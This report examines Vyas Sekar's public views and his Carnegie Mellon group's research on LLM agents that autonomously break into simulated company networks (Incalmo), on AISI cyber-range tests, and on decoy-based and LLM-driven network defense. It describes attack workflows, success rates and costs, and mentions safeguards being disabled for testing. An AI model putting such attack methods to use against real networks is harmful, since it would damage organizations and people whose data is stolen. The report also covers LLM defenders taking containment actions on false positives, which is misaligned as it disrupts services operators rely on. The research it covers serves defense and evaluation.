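# Vyas Sekar's public views on AI-enabled cyberattacks and AI-driven network defense

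## Vyas Sekar and the sources for his views

Vyas Sekar is a professor at Carnegie Mellon University who studies computer network security. In 2025, a research group he helps supervise showed that large language models (LLMs) such as Claude and GPT could carry out attacks across simulated company networks without human direction. Sekar and his colleagues have since commented publicly on what such systems will do for attackers and defenders.

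Vyas Sekar is the Tan Family Professor of Electrical and Computer Engineering at Carnegie Mellon University, with a courtesy appointment in computer science, according to his faculty profile, *Vyas Sekar*. He and Lujo Bauer co-direct the Future Enterprise Security Initiative at CyLab, the university's security and privacy institute. They also run CyLab's newer Cyber Autonomy Initiative, according to a CyLab announcement (2026). Sekar co-founded Rockfish Data, which sells synthetic data (artificial records that imitate real ones), and is chief scientist at Conviva, which measures how well streamed video reaches viewers.

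Most of his expertise is in networks. The university lists his topics as including network monitoring, network security, distributed systems, video delivery and power grid security. It doesn't list AI safety, although he has published on generative adversarial networks, an older family of models that produce artificial images and data. His expertise therefore applies directly to how intruders move through a company's computers, but less to whether AI systems might escape human control.

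### Agents, red teams and multi-host attacks

An LLM on its own takes in text and produces text. An LLM agent is an LLM connected to software that runs the tools specified in the model's output and returns the results to it as new text. The model then generates its next step, and the process repeats. If one of the tools is a network scanner, the agent can start a scan and use the resulting list of machines to select which to examine. The agent is autonomous if no person has to choose or approve its steps.

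A red team attacks an organization's network, with permission, to find weaknesses before a real attacker does. Red teams have traditionally consisted of skilled people and are expensive, so many organizations make do with a vulnerability scanner, a program that only looks for known flaws. Brian Singer, the doctoral student who led the Carnegie Mellon attack study, explained the difference in *Autonomous cyberattacks*, a 2025 interview with a Norwegian security company for the mnemonic security podcast. A scanner might find one flaw in one web server. Singer's group wanted a system that would use the flaw to take over the server, keep control of it, and search from there for a way into the next machine.

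That is a multi-host attack, a host being any computer on a network. Early versions of the study call it a multistage attack. Researchers had mostly tested LLMs on capture-the-flag challenges, which are hacking puzzles that typically involve a single website or machine. In a multi-host attack, the attacker also has to work out an unfamiliar network's layout from the inside and notice when something found on one machine, such as a password, is useful on another.

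*Incalmo* (2025), the paper on the attack study, uses the 2017 breach of Equifax, an American credit-reporting company, as an example. The intruders got in through public-facing web servers that ran software with a known flaw. They found stored passwords on the company's systems, used them to open databases deeper in the network, and copied personal records on roughly 147 million people.

Companies usually keep the details of break-ins private, which makes it hard for academics to study realistic attacks. Equifax was an exception because Congress investigated and published a long account of the network, the vulnerable software and the intruders' steps. Singer told the mnemonic security podcast that the team used that account to build a copy out of virtual machines in the cloud, with the same software and as close a layout as they could manage. Building it took a few weeks. They had no access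 to Equifax's own systems, so the copy's accuracy depends on the congressional report and some informed guesses about details such as firewall rules.

### The collaborators and their backers

Carnegie Mellon University's press release of 24 July 2025, *Carnegie Mellon Researchers Demonstrate That LLMs Can Autonomously Plan and Execute Real-World Cyberattacks*, credits Singer with leading the attack study and describes Bauer and Sekar as its faculty advisors. The trade publication HSToday's article *Carnegie Mellon Researchers Show How AI Can Autonomously Hack Enterprise Networks* names three more team members: Keane Lucas, who works at Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, and two Carnegie Mellon students, Lakshmi Adiga and Meghna Jain.

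Anthropic became involved in the project through a friendship between Singer and Lucas, who used to sit in neighboring cubicles. Singer had spent about five years building software that made it easier for people to program automated attackers and defenders. He said on the mnemonic security podcast that Lucas phoned him within a week or two of joining Anthropic to ask whether an LLM could use the software that had helped human programmers so much. They built a prototype in another week or two. It worked far better than they had expected, and they spent the next three to six months finding out why.

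Anthropic gave the team technical advice and credits to use its models for free, and it employs one of the researchers. Singer recalled that when the system ran into trouble, Anthropic's staff would suggest changes to get more out of the models. The company said its interest was safety, and that it wanted to know whether a model it released could do this kind of harm and how to measure that. But Anthropic also sells models and relies partly on a reputation for taking their dangers seriously, so a striking demonstration of what an LLM can do helps both its sales and its reputation.

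Anthropic's sponsorship is probably not a strong reason to doubt the results. *Incalmo* reports that the choice of LLM was not critical, and that the software around the model mattered more than the model's size. A sponsor trying to advertise its own models would be unlikely to choose that finding. Outsiders also had an early chance to examine the work, because the researchers presented a version of it in May 2025 at a security workshop hosted by OpenAI, Anthropic's main competitor.

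Amazon was a founding sponsor of the Future Enterprise Security Initiative, which supported the attack study, and in September 2026 CyLab announced that Amazon would also be a founding sponsor of the Cyber Autonomy Initiative. In return, Amazon can contribute to the research direction and take part in the initiative's technical advisory work. Its cloud business sells security products, so it has a commercial reason to want research on automated defense. Sekar has a professional reason, since he and Bauer direct two research programmes in autonomous cyber defense, the field in which they urge the United States to invest. Academics who give policy advice are very often in this position, but it is a reason to check the recommendation against the experiments rather than accept it on authority.

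### How much of the record is Sekar's own

The public record contains a good deal about Sekar's research on AI and cyberattacks but little of his own commentary on it. The sources differ in how directly they reflect his views.

The most direct sources are two items from mid-September 2026. In the Amazon announcement on September 15, CyLab quoted Sekar as saying, "Capabilities that seemed experimental even a year ago are quickly becoming practical." He added that defenders have to move just as fast to understand both the risks and the opportunities. The words are his, but they come from a press release welcoming a sponsor, where people don't expect much doubt, and the remark is too general to test against an experiment.

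The other is CBS News' *Risk of AI "going rogue is very real"* (2026), a television interview with Kristine Sorensen of CBS Pittsburgh. Its web page carries an image dated 16 September. CBS identified the guest only as a Carnegie Mellon professor who specializes in AI security, but Carnegie Mellon lists the interview among Sekar's media appearances. The page has the video, a headline and a two-sentence description but no transcript, so the headline's summary of his position needs more care than a printed quotation would.

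The university lists more of his press appearances, but most are about other topics, such as whether hackers can lift fingerprints from photographs, how to protect an iPhone, the danger of public charging ports, the privacy of Facebook messages, and the security of the power grid. Two entries touch on AI, and both are about data. Sekar told Axios that AI-generated data is "an amazingly useful technology" but runs into problems if people use it indiscriminately. He has a stake in the subject because Rockfish Data sells such data.

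The second entry is *Why AI Is Creating a Data Security Crisis*, which the Carnegie Mellon University list credits to the Wall Street Journal. In it, Sekar calls data "a double-edged sword". He says modern AI depends on data, yet every piece of it is also "a toxic asset" that can seriously harm a business after a breach. The list gives no date for the article and doesn't show whether the Journal's reporters wrote it or an advertiser paid for it. The Journal publishes both kinds of article, so it is unconfirmed whether Sekar made the remarks to a Journal reporter. He was discussing the risk of holding data, not how AI helps attackers.

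*Using AI to Defend Against Cyber Threats*, an undated Carnegie Mellon University policy brief by Bauer and Sekar, gives a fuller written statement of Sekar's views. It summarizes the attack study, so it dates from 2025 or later. It is the best single source for what Sekar thinks should happen, because it presents an argument and a list of recommendations under his name. However, there is no way to tell which of the two wrote any given line or felt strongly about it.

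Some of the brief's wording may come from someone other than Bauer or Sekar. They write that only big companies can afford professional tests by "expensive human red teams", and then perhaps only "once or twice a year". HSToday attributes an almost identical sentence to Singer. Sekar endorsed the point by signing the brief, but the overlap is a reason not to treat every phrase in it as his own.

The jointly written papers are less direct evidence of Sekar's own views. *Incalmo* first appeared in January 2025, and the team expanded it that November from 10 test networks to 40. Its title has also changed, and the July 2025 press release refers to the same work as *On the Feasibility of Using LLMs to Autonomously Execute Multi-host Network Attacks*. As a coauthor, Sekar shares responsibility for the findings, but a paper by half a dozen people is poor evidence of how worried or hopeful any one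 of them is. This also applies to the group's work on deception, the use of decoys to distract and catch intruders, which is the other research behind the brief.

The 2025 publicity materials are the least direct sources for Sekar's views, though they supplied most of the memorable lines. Every quotation in Carnegie Mellon University's July release is from Singer, including "We're entering an era of AI versus AI in cybersecurity" and his caution that the system would not "take down the internet tomorrow". The quotations in HSToday's article, which carries a note that AI helped to produce it, are also Singer's. Singer gave the podcast interview too, before the November in which he expected to receive his doctorate. The release and the article identify Sekar as an advisor and a member of the team but do not quote him.

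Sekar supervised the work and very likely agrees with most of what his student told reporters, but that is a guess, and a risky one on a subject where tone matters so much (how alarmed to be, how soon). This report therefore attributes each quotation to the person who gave it, the brief to Bauer and Sekar together, and each experimental result to the team that obtained it. Beyond the two items of September 2026, there appears to be no public interview, talk or post from 2025 or 2026 in which Sekar alone sets out his views on AI-enabled attacks, so his private opinions cannot be described with confidence.

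The available sources are enough to establish Sekar's main claims. He and his collaborators hold that LLMs, with the right software around them, reduce the skill and money needed for a serious network attack, and that the same systems can let organizations test their own defenses cheaply and often. In their brief, Bauer and Sekar argue that protections designed for human attackers and working at human speed will no longer be sufficient, and that networks need automated defense. Judging by the CBS News headline for the 2026 interview, Sekar thought the risk of AI "going rogue" was real but the dire warnings about it were misplaced.

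## The 2025 attack study: less skill needed, cheaper security testing

The claim that LLMs make network attacks easier and cheaper rests mainly on the experiments in *Incalmo*. Singer, Bauer, Sekar and their colleagues first tested whether LLMs could already attack a whole network using existing software. The LLMs mostly failed, and how they failed influenced the system the team built next.

### Why LLMs failed when they typed their own commands

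In existing systems, the LLM writes terminal commands, and the output of each one goes into its context, the text it works from. The team tested four such systems on 10 simulated networks. The best, ExpertPromptShell, used a prompt the team wrote with an expert from a leading LLM company. It captured some valuable data in two of the networks, while the other three systems captured none.

The researchers then compared the logs with correct solutions they had worked out by hand. In the two networks where ExpertPromptShell did best, 47–90% of its steps, depending on the model and network, were irrelevant to any working attack. For example, it tried to guess passwords and attacked services that had no usable flaw. Another system, PentestGPT, often recommended covering the attacker's tracks on the attacker's own computer.

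Even when a step was relevant, the model got the commands wrong 6–41% of the time. Such errors are damaging in a multi-host attack because a model that fails to break into one machine also can't see any of the machines beyond it.

The context also filled with irrelevant output. In one run the model issued 108 commands, one of which returned more than 30,000 characters of file paths. The team thinks models lose track of their overall plan in that much text.

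Caldera, an older attack tool with no LLM, failed too. It has more than 1,000 ready-made actions, but it frequently attacked the computer it was running on. So an attacker needed both reliable actions and a good way to choose among them, and an LLM with only general knowledge lacked the reliable actions.

### How Incalmo divides the work

In Incalmo, the LLM acts only as a planner, choosing from five high-level tasks: scan a network, move to another machine, gain greater privileges on a machine, search it for information, and copy data out. Task agents turn each choice into working actions. In the main version, these agents are ordinary programs without an LLM that follow methods professional red teams already use.

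Other software handles the memory problem. One service stores everything the attack has uncovered in a database, which the planner can query for particular facts. Another works out possible routes from captured machines to a chosen target. A third keeps a stable connection to the captured machines, so that new steps don't require breaking in again.

The team described one run on its copy of the Equifax network, with Claude Sonnet 4 as the planner. The model started with a goal, some basic details of the network and an explanation of Incalmo's functions. It had the task agents scan the outward-facing machines and take over a web server, which was a dead end. It then chose the other web server and ordered a search, which found stored passwords. The model used them to reach the databases, and Incalmo copied data from all 48 in 54 minutes. The LLM planned the recovery from the dead end, but human-written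 software carried out the break-ins.

### Results on 40 networks

The team tested Incalmo on MHBench, its own set of simulated networks. Anthropic's summary of the early version, which had 10 networks, reported that five were fully compromised and four were partly compromised. In November 2025, the team added 30 networks with computer-generated layouts. Each of the 40 networks has between 22 and 50 computers.

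Incalmo and ExpertPromptShell, the best earlier system, both used Sonnet 4 and had five attempts at each network, each limited to 75 minutes. Incalmo captured at least one key asset, meaning an important machine or set of data, in 37 of the 40 networks, while ExpertPromptShell did so in 3. Incalmo succeeded on all five attempts in 28 networks. Successful attacks took 12 to 54 minutes and cost at most $15 in model fees.

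These are very good results, but 37 out of 40 isn't the chance of breaking into a typical company. A network counted as a success if at least one of five attempts captured at least one asset. The team also used a program to confirm that every network contained a route to every target, so all 40 were breakable by design. The networks had no defenders, and their flaws were already publicly known.

The same team built the networks and the attack tools, so the results may not show how well Incalmo would do elsewhere. Anthropic noted that the researchers had made some of the tools with these scenarios in mind, and that a threat to real networks would require new ones. In an email quoted by CIO Dive, Singer said of the 10-network version that it was "unclear how well Incalmo generalizes to other networks". The tests on 30 generated layouts show that Incalmo can find its way around networks that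 nobody arranged by hand, but not that its agents can handle flaws outside their library.

### How much skill an attacker still needs

Anthropic concluded that LLMs could lower the barriers to complex attacks, and *Incalmo* acknowledges that autonomous attack tools can "lower the bar for bad actors". The team's component tests, most of which used 10 of the networks, help show whose skill the system replaces.

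The choice of model made little difference. The team tried 10 LLMs as planners, and each captured a key asset in six to nine of the 10 networks. Small models with Incalmo succeeded in nine networks, while larger models with ExpertPromptShell succeeded in two. On the Equifax copy, Anthropic's small Haiku 3.5 model took data from every database with Incalmo, but the much stronger Sonnet 4 had obtained only one file without it.

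Removing the five high-level tasks hurt the models' results far more than removing the planner's access to its database and route-finding service. When the team replaced the tasks with 19 smaller actions from the same library but kept both services, none of the 10 models succeeded in any of the 10 networks. When the team kept the tasks but cut the planner off from the services, the models succeeded in one to five fewer networks.

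In another test, the researchers replaced the task agents with LLMs. When Sonnet 3.5 did both the planning and the work of all five agents, it failed in all three networks tested. Replacing one agent at a time worked better, and an LLM agent for moving between machines succeeded in all three. To limit costs, the team allowed each LLM agent only 10 exchanges per task, so allowing more might have prevented some of the failures.

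These tests suggest that the expertise had moved into reusable software rather than the LLM itself. Experts had packaged the difficult parts of an intrusion so that a modest LLM could direct them. This lowers the skill barrier because once someone has written a task agent, anyone with a copy can use it. But users still have to install Incalmo, connect it to a model and add tools for flaws it doesn't cover, and the study didn't test it with unskilled users. The claim that attackers need less skill is well supported, but the study doesn't measure how much less.

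### What newer models can do without such software

The study tested models that are now old, and it didn't include the strongest ones available in 2025. The researchers couldn't test OpenAI's reasoning models or GPT-5 because OpenAI's safeguards blocked the attacks.

The best evidence on newer models comes from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI. Its cyber ranges are simulated networks much like those in MHBench. In April 2026, AISI reported that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to complete a 32-step attack on one of them, a small, weakly defended company network, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts.

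Eight months later, AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) described a much harder test. Zero Energy is a simulated company network with stronger security controls and no deliberately planted way in. Both OpenAI models broke into it without human help in every completed run. The company's earlier GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time.

According to Constantin (2026), *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, AISI spent five months designing, building and securing the network with the security firm SpecterOps, and the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reviewed the design. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs, at a median of 15.4 hours and $168 in model usage. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in all 11 of its runs that finished, at a median of 42.6 hours and $429.

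The models formed hypotheses, ran experiments, and built or repaired their own tools, which AISI hadn't seen before in its ranges. This is the most relevant detail for Sekar's group because in 2025, people had to supply reliable tools in advance, and the models failed without them. The strongest models of late 2026 have much of that expertise themselves, apparently without needing specific training for it. According to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*, AISI sees such skills as increasingly a by-product of general improvements in autonomy and programming.

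An outside evaluation partly supports this. In *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, the security company Irregular found that the model had an average success rate of 59% on end-to-end attack scenarios, compared with 27% for GPT-5.6 Sol. But neither model solved any "Elite"-tier challenges in a separate test on real software and hardware.

AISI's result doesn't show that anyone with a ChatGPT account can break into a company. AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) warns that the testers had disabled the models' cyber safeguards, so public versions may behave differently. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) adds that no security team was watching the network and that a setup error gave the model a head start.

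Attackers can avoid a company's safeguards by using open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. These models are weaker, and trailed the leading closed models by about seven months on AISI's 32-step attack, according to The Decoder. AISI cautioned that its comparison couldn't be used to predict whether open models would repeat the more recent jumps in ability. Open models can also be much cheaper. A long run on the range cost $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, compared with about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6. An unskilled attacker who can't get past the safeguards on the best models probably still benefits from software like Incalmo, though perhaps not for much longer.

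### The case for automated red teaming

The same low cost and low skill requirement could help defenders. Bauer and Sekar write in their brief that human red teams are too expensive for small companies and rare even at big ones. In the Carnegie Mellon University press release, Singer predicted that AI systems would "continuously test networks for vulnerabilities", including those of small organizations. Frequent testing matters because networks change, and a test in January can't find a password that someone leaves on a server in March.

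If a company ran Incalmo once a week and every run cost $15, the highest cost in the study, it would pay 52 × $15 = $780 a year in model fees. At GPT-6.2 Astra's median cost on Zero Energy, weekly runs would cost 52 × $168 = $8,736 a year.

Neither sum includes staff or setup. Someone has to install the system, specify which assets matter, make sure it doesn't disrupt the business, and read and act on the results. A small company that can't afford a red team may well have no one who can do this. The study measured only model fees, which may be the smallest part of such a company's total cost.

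A bigger problem is that Incalmo captured every key asset in only 9 of the 40 networks. It captured at least half of them in 21 networks and fewer than half in the other 19, including three where it captured none. The score of 37 out of 40 is relevant to an attacker, who needs only one route to something valuable, but 9 out of 40 is closer to the right measure for a defender, who needs to find all the routes.

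The team reached the 9 by pooling the assets from all five attempts at each network, so a single weekly run would usually find the same number or fewer. The study also counted the assets captured rather than the routes to them. If two weaknesses lead to the same database, a run that captures it through one earns full credit and may leave the other undiscovered.

Repeating the test every week would help only with misses that vary from run to run. Some misses in the study had systematic causes. Sometimes the planner captured one asset and stopped, although it could have queried the route-finding service for more. The three complete failures came in networks that required scans from both outside and inside, and the planner didn't account for scans from different places giving different results. The team thinks that better route-finding software and further training could fix these problems.

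A successful run is more informative than an unsuccessful one. If Incalmo reaches the customer database, the company learns of a working attack route and can see which flaws combined to create it. If Incalmo finds nothing, the network may still be vulnerable. The study didn't run human red teams on the same networks, so it doesn't show whether they would have missed less. For an organization that does no testing, a partial test for a few dollars is still an improvement, as long as the organization doesn't treat a clean result as proof of security.

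### Publishing a dual-use tool

The team publicly released Incalmo's code and the test networks. *Incalmo* acknowledges that the system is dual-use and explains why the authors, including Sekar, thought the benefits outweighed the harms. They argue that programs that find bugs or generate attacks have a long history and have often helped defenders more than attackers. They also argue that defenders should have the same advantages as criminals, who were already using LLMs, and that open code lets other researchers check the results. Before publishing, the team told the leading LLM companies what it had found so the companies could monitor or block this kind of use.

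The objection is that an attacker can use a new tool on the day it comes out, while a small organization has to hear about it, run it, understand the results and then repair its systems, perhaps with no security staff. Even Equifax, a large company, was breached through a flaw that had been public for two months. A tool that finds weaknesses faster helps whichever side acts on them first, and that often won't be the small organization.

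Events in 2026 lend this objection some support. *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) reported an NCSC warning that organizations in several sectors had suffered attacks involving AI frameworks "originally designed for red teaming". The agency attributed much of the fall in attackers' costs to the wide availability of such frameworks, cheap open models, and illegal resellers of access to commercial models. Incalmo was not among the six frameworks it named, so this is evidence about the kind of tool rather than the team's own release.

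It also weakens one of the team's safeguards. When the researchers wrote the paper, they had gotten meaningful results only with closed models, so warning the companies behind those models covered most of the danger. They expected open models to improve enough to replace the closed ones, which they noted would help others reproduce the work. Open models have since improved, and a company can't withdraw or monitor a model that an attacker runs on a private computer.

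Other evidence supports the 2025 study. The NCSC said that the attacks it had seen exploited no new kinds of weakness and that the tools gave typical attackers no capability they couldn't already get. The frameworks were also easy to detect because they made a lot of noise on a network, though the agency warned that future ones might be stealthier. Defenders are gaining from AI as well. The NCSC's chief executive, Richard Horne, said AI was helping people find and fix flaws faster than ever, according to Martin (2026), in *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*. He cited the Linux kernel project, which had patched more than a thousand vulnerabilities in a month.

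But that example is about software makers, and a patch protects a small business only after someone installs it. Martin (2026) reported in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* that Dave Chismon, a senior NCSC official, expected AI to help attackers more than defenders for now. At that point, in September, record numbers of patches hadn't yet brought a comparable rise in attacks. By late November, the NCSC was reporting a marked rise in AI-assisted attacks.

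The history of earlier tools supports publication less than the paper suggests, because many of those tools needed a skilled operator, which limited who could misuse them, and Incalmo is meant to remove that need. Still, withholding one university prototype would probably have changed little once several similar frameworks were circulating. The NCSC says that ordinary good security practice would have prevented nearly everything it has seen. If so, many victims struggle mainly to fix known problems, and cheaper red teaming helps them only if they have the time and staff to make the repairs.

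## The deception experiments and the call for automated defense

In their policy brief for Carnegie Mellon University, *Using AI to Defend Against Cyber Threats*, Bauer and Sekar argue that the United States should invest in autonomous cyber defense, meaning software that detects and responds to attacks without waiting for a person. They rely on the attack study with Incalmo and on their group's experiments with decoys, such as fake computers, passwords and files.

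The undated brief probably appeared on 14 July 2025. Carnegie Mellon University released more than two dozen white papers on energy and AI that day, the day before it hosted an energy summit, and cybersecurity was among the topics. The university's 2025 companion brief on the power grid links to Bauer and Sekar's brief. If the date is right, Bauer and Sekar were relying on the early version of the attack study, which had 10 networks rather than 40.

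### Defenses that assume a human attacker

Bauer and Sekar's argument is mostly about speed. Companies now use AI to write code and automate work, so they add features faster than they can secure them. Meanwhile, energy, water, transportation, health care and finance increasingly depend on automated systems. The defenses around those systems assume a human attacker. Staff write access rules in advance and respond to trouble at a human pace. Bauer and Sekar expect automated attackers to move too fast for these defenses.

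The available figures support them on speed. Incalmo's successful attacks took less than an hour, while *COHORT* (Frydman, Zilberman and colleagues, 2026) cites IBM data showing that companies take several weeks on average to contain a breach. But the brief simplifies current practice. *COHORT* notes that commercial products already respond automatically to known kinds of attack by following playbooks. Those products can't devise a new response when the playbook doesn't cover the attack, which an autonomous defender would have to do.

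In the brief, Bauer and Sekar recommend a national research and innovation strategy for autonomous cyber defense and investment in research on what the most advanced AI models can and can't do as attackers. They also call for realistic test networks, datasets and benchmarks that pit many kinds of defense against many kinds of attack. Finally, they want the country to evaluate ways for universities, companies and public agencies to put the results into practice, including open and closed-door security evaluations.

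Bauer and Sekar recommend only research and evaluation. They don't ask any power company to hand its network over to an AI system now, so their recommendations are more cautious than the brief's opening, which describes a "pivotal moment". The web version also names no budget or responsible agency, so it is more of a research agenda than a plan a legislator could adopt.

The National Academies' *Implications of AI for Cybersecurity* (2026) supports the call for better benchmarks. It found no widely accepted framework for evaluating what AI can do in cyberattacks or tracking how that changes. Sekar had encountered a similar problem in power grid research, according to Carnegie Mellon University's *Power Shift*. He and his colleagues interviewed 18 grid security specialists about four major threats and found wide disagreement over how likely or dangerous they were. Sekar blamed "ad hoc simulation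 and modeling methodologies" and errors in the data, and called for standard public toolkits and datasets.

Bauer and Sekar also announced plans for public leaderboards that would rank AI attackers and defenders on realistic networks. *The Cyber Autonomy Arena: Establishing Systems Level Competitive Leaderboards for Network Security* (Singer, Adiga and colleagues, 2026) presented a first version. Its abstract reports that LLM defenders could stop LLM attackers, but gives no scores. The organizers will have to guard against cheating. *Dynamic Cyber Ranges* (Mayoral-Vilches, Sanz-Gómez and colleagues, 2026) describes LLM agents retrieving published solutions during tests on simulated networks.

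### How Perry works

The evidence on deception comes from *Perry* (Singer, Saquib and colleagues, 2025), which describes a system of the same name for testing deception defenses before installing them. An operator describes an attacker, a defender and a network, and Perry builds the network from virtual machines and runs the attacker against the defender. It records how much data the attacker stole, how many computers it infected, how long the attack took and how many decoys the defender used.

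The operator writes these descriptions at a high level. For example, the operator might place decoy computers around the network and fake passwords on real servers, wait for a machine to contact a decoy, and then restore that machine from a clean copy. Perry translates each step into commands for the particular network. It also translates raw logs into simple events, such as a computer using a fake password. Other parts of the system track the network's state and work out which routes an attacker could take.

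A defender like the one above took 467 lines of code with ordinary tools and 44 with Perry, and the same description works on other networks. The team ran 55 scenarios, drawing on five scripted attackers, four basic deception strategies and five networks of 20 to 50 computers. Two of the networks imitate those involved in the Equifax breach and the 2021 ransomware attack on Colonial Pipeline, an American fuel company.

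### What the decoys achieved

Decoys that stayed in place mostly just delayed attackers. One layered strategy combined decoy computers with fake data and fake passwords that worked on the decoys. It delayed an attacker modeled on the Equifax intruders by 49%, but an attacker that already knew the network's layout by only about 3%. The informed attacker stole all the data before it touched a decoy.

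Singer and colleagues found that reactive defenders could stop many of the attacks that fixed decoys only slowed. When a captured machine contacted a decoy, the defender could identify the machine and restore it.

Noticing that contact requires good monitoring. The team added software that records what programs ask a computer's operating system to do, and tested it against two scripted attackers on all five networks. It reduced the attackers' success by 40–100%. In their introduction, Singer and colleagues describe this as a reduction in stolen data, but on the Colonial Pipeline network the attackers were trying to take over 15 devices that control physical equipment. Results were weakest on that network, where one attacker still reached 60% of its goals and the other 40%. It is also the most relevant of the five networks to protecting critical infrastructure.

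According to the paper's introduction, a leaked false map of the network slowed an attacker by a factor of 3.2. But in the detailed results, the false map alone slowed the attacker by 54.5%. The larger effect came when the team also crowded decoys into the part of the network containing the industrial equipment. This left less important computers easier to capture.

### Whether deception defeats AI attackers

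Bauer and Sekar write that decoys, when defenders use them well, delay AI intruders and "help defeat most of these AI-driven attackers". In context, "these" refers to the AI red teams from the attack study. But the Perry paper reports no tests against Incalmo. The tests it describes used one LLM, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which issued its own commands, an approach that mostly failed in the attack study even without decoys.

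The team ran this attacker 10 times without decoys and 10 times against each of three deception strategies. It stole data in two of the runs without decoys and in none of the 30 runs with them. Two successes are very few to draw conclusions from. If decoys made no difference, the chance of both successes occurring in the 10 runs without decoys would be (10/40) × (9/39), or about 6%.

The evidence that decoys distracted the model is much stronger, since it spent 88–92% of its commands on them. But the model would probably have failed anyway, so its distraction is little evidence of how decoys would affect a capable attacker. Incalmo carries out its steps reliably, like Perry's scripted attackers, which usually got past fixed decoys eventually. The paper, more cautious than the brief, calls the result early and says that deception "may be a promising defense". The experiments support that wording,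 but not a claim about most AI attackers.

The experiments also don't show that decoys are the best use of a defender's time. *Optional Traps* (2026) points out that few studies compare a network that uses deception with an equally hardened one that has no decoys. Fixing the flaw in Equifax's web servers would have closed the intruders' way in, so a fair test would compare decoys with repairs of similar cost.

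### Attackers that expect decoys

An attacker who can recognize decoys can avoid them. Against human attackers, the possibility of deception alone seems to help the defender. *Rouxii* (2026) describes an experiment with 130 professional red-teamers in which those told to expect deception made less progress and put in more effort, even when they couldn't reliably spot the decoys.

AI attackers may respond differently. According to *Say Shibboleth* (2026), the AI attacker Rouxii correctly identified open-source decoy computers 97% of the time when its instructions included specific clues, compared with 19% without them. That is a serious problem for deception because many attackers can reuse clues written by one person. *LLM-Based Penetration Testing in the Presence of Honeypots* (2026) notes that deception research has often treated an attacker's ability to recognize decoys as fixed.

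Defenders can change their decoys too. *Say Shibboleth* describes two newer systems. One adds fake files and services during an attack, based on what the attacker has done so far, and the other keeps its fake responses consistent. The 97% figure comes from publicly available decoys, which are the easiest kind to study in advance. A decoy also doesn't have to fool an attacker for long, because nobody has a normal reason to use it and one contact can be enough to raise an alarm. Still, decoys will probably need regular updating, which is a burden for the small organizations that most need cheap defenses.

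### Defenders that choose their own response

Perry's reactive defenders act automatically, but a person chose the response in advance. *PocketAgents* (Barbieri, Ferraz and Pereira Júnior, 2026) builds on Perry with defenders that have more discretion. When a sensor raises an alert, an LLM searches a limited set of network records and writes a report in a fixed format. Ordinary software blocks the suspicious connection only after checking that the report is complete and requests an approved action, so the LLM never controls the network directly.

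The researchers ran 18 trials against a scripted attack. In 13, the defender contained the attack on the first computer and no files were lost. The block came 26 to 76 seconds after the LLM received its first prompt, not counting the time needed to raise the alert. In four trials the software rejected the LLM's output as invalid, and in one the output called for no action. In each of these five, the attacker infected seven computers and stole four files. Rejecting invalid output keeps a garbled command from damaging the network but leaves the attack running.

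GPT-5.2 contained the attack in all six of its trials, Claude 3.5 Haiku in five of six, and GPT-4o mini in two of six. Current models would probably make fewer formatting errors. But all 18 trials used the same attack on the same small network, so they don't show how the defenders would handle an attacker that changes its plan.

Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues tested that harder case by setting LLM defenders against an LLM attacker, partly on the Carnegie Mellon team's MHBench networks. On two of those networks, the best defensive setup cut the attacker's success from 100% to zero. Most of the researchers work for companies that sell AI security tools or test networks, so they have a commercial interest in the results.

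Their summary gives the attacker's success rate against defended networks as 0 to 55%, but they also reported a worse result. On a simulated corporate network, a small defending model detected the attacker 10 times faster than Claude Opus 4.6 did, but then failed to replace passwords and locked itself out. The attacker compromised 11 of the 13 computers, the same number as with no defender. Bauer and Sekar are right that defenders need to be fast, but speed alone did not protect this network.

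### The cost of a wrong response

An autonomous defense system can shut down a working service by mistake. That might keep a few office workers from logging in for an afternoon, but at a hospital, power company or water plant it could do as much harm as the attack.

*OpenSec* (Barnes, 2026) tested whether LLMs act too readily when some of the evidence is misleading. GPT-5.2 took action to contain a threat in all 40 of its test episodes, with a false-positive rate of 82.5%. Claude Sonnet 4.5 acted in 62.5% of its episodes, with a false-positive rate of 45%. The models identified the real threat whenever they acted, so Barnes concluded that they lacked restraint rather than the ability to detect attacks. These rates come from deliberately difficult cases and would probably be lower in ordinary use.

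GPT-5.2 was also the model with a perfect record in the PocketAgents trials. Every block in those trials hit the attacker's server, but Barbieri and colleagues acknowledge that they ran no trials with only harmless traffic, so they couldn't measure false alarms. An attacker could cause false alarms by planting evidence that leads the defender to cut off something important. The list of approved actions limits the damage, but blocking even one connection can disrupt a shared service.

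One answer is to test each response on a copy of the network first. Frydman and colleagues had LLMs write new defenses, applied them to a simulated network and replayed the attack. Of the defenses from the full system, 46.7% disrupted the attack and kept basic connections working, while about 12% broke those connections. The connection test was simple, so it could have missed damage to particular applications. A person still has to install any defense that passes. This process is much safer than letting an LLM act directly, but it gives up some of the speed that Bauer and Sekar want and requires an accurate copy of the network.

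Another answer is to let software act alone only where a mistake would do little harm. Decoys help here because contact with one is a much clearer warning than unusual traffic on a busy server. But the example defender in the Perry paper responds by restoring the real machine that touched the decoy, which might be fine for a laptop and dangerous for a computer that controls a pump. A utility could let software isolate laptops automatically and require a person's approval for anything that affects the pumps. *The Path to Autonomous Cyberdefense* (2025), an article from Oak Ridge National Laboratory, similarly proposes agents that assist human defenders by automating critical steps.

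For the most important equipment, the Idaho National Laboratory promotes limiting how much of it attackers can reach through a network, which doesn't depend on an AI system making the right decision in seconds. The brief would be stronger if it compared autonomous defense with this approach. It also includes little about rules for automated responses, although *Governing Machine-speed Cyber Defence* finds that current regulations lack key safeguards for defensive actions that could have effects across borders or escalate a conflict.

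### Whether AI favors attack or defense

The case for urgency depends partly on whether AI helps attackers or defenders more. The National Academies expect it to favor attackers in the near term. Attackers can automate their search for weaknesses, while defenders have to check alerts, coordinate teams and install patches without breaking anything. The Academies think AI could shift the balance toward defenders over the longer term, given sustained investment and coordination.

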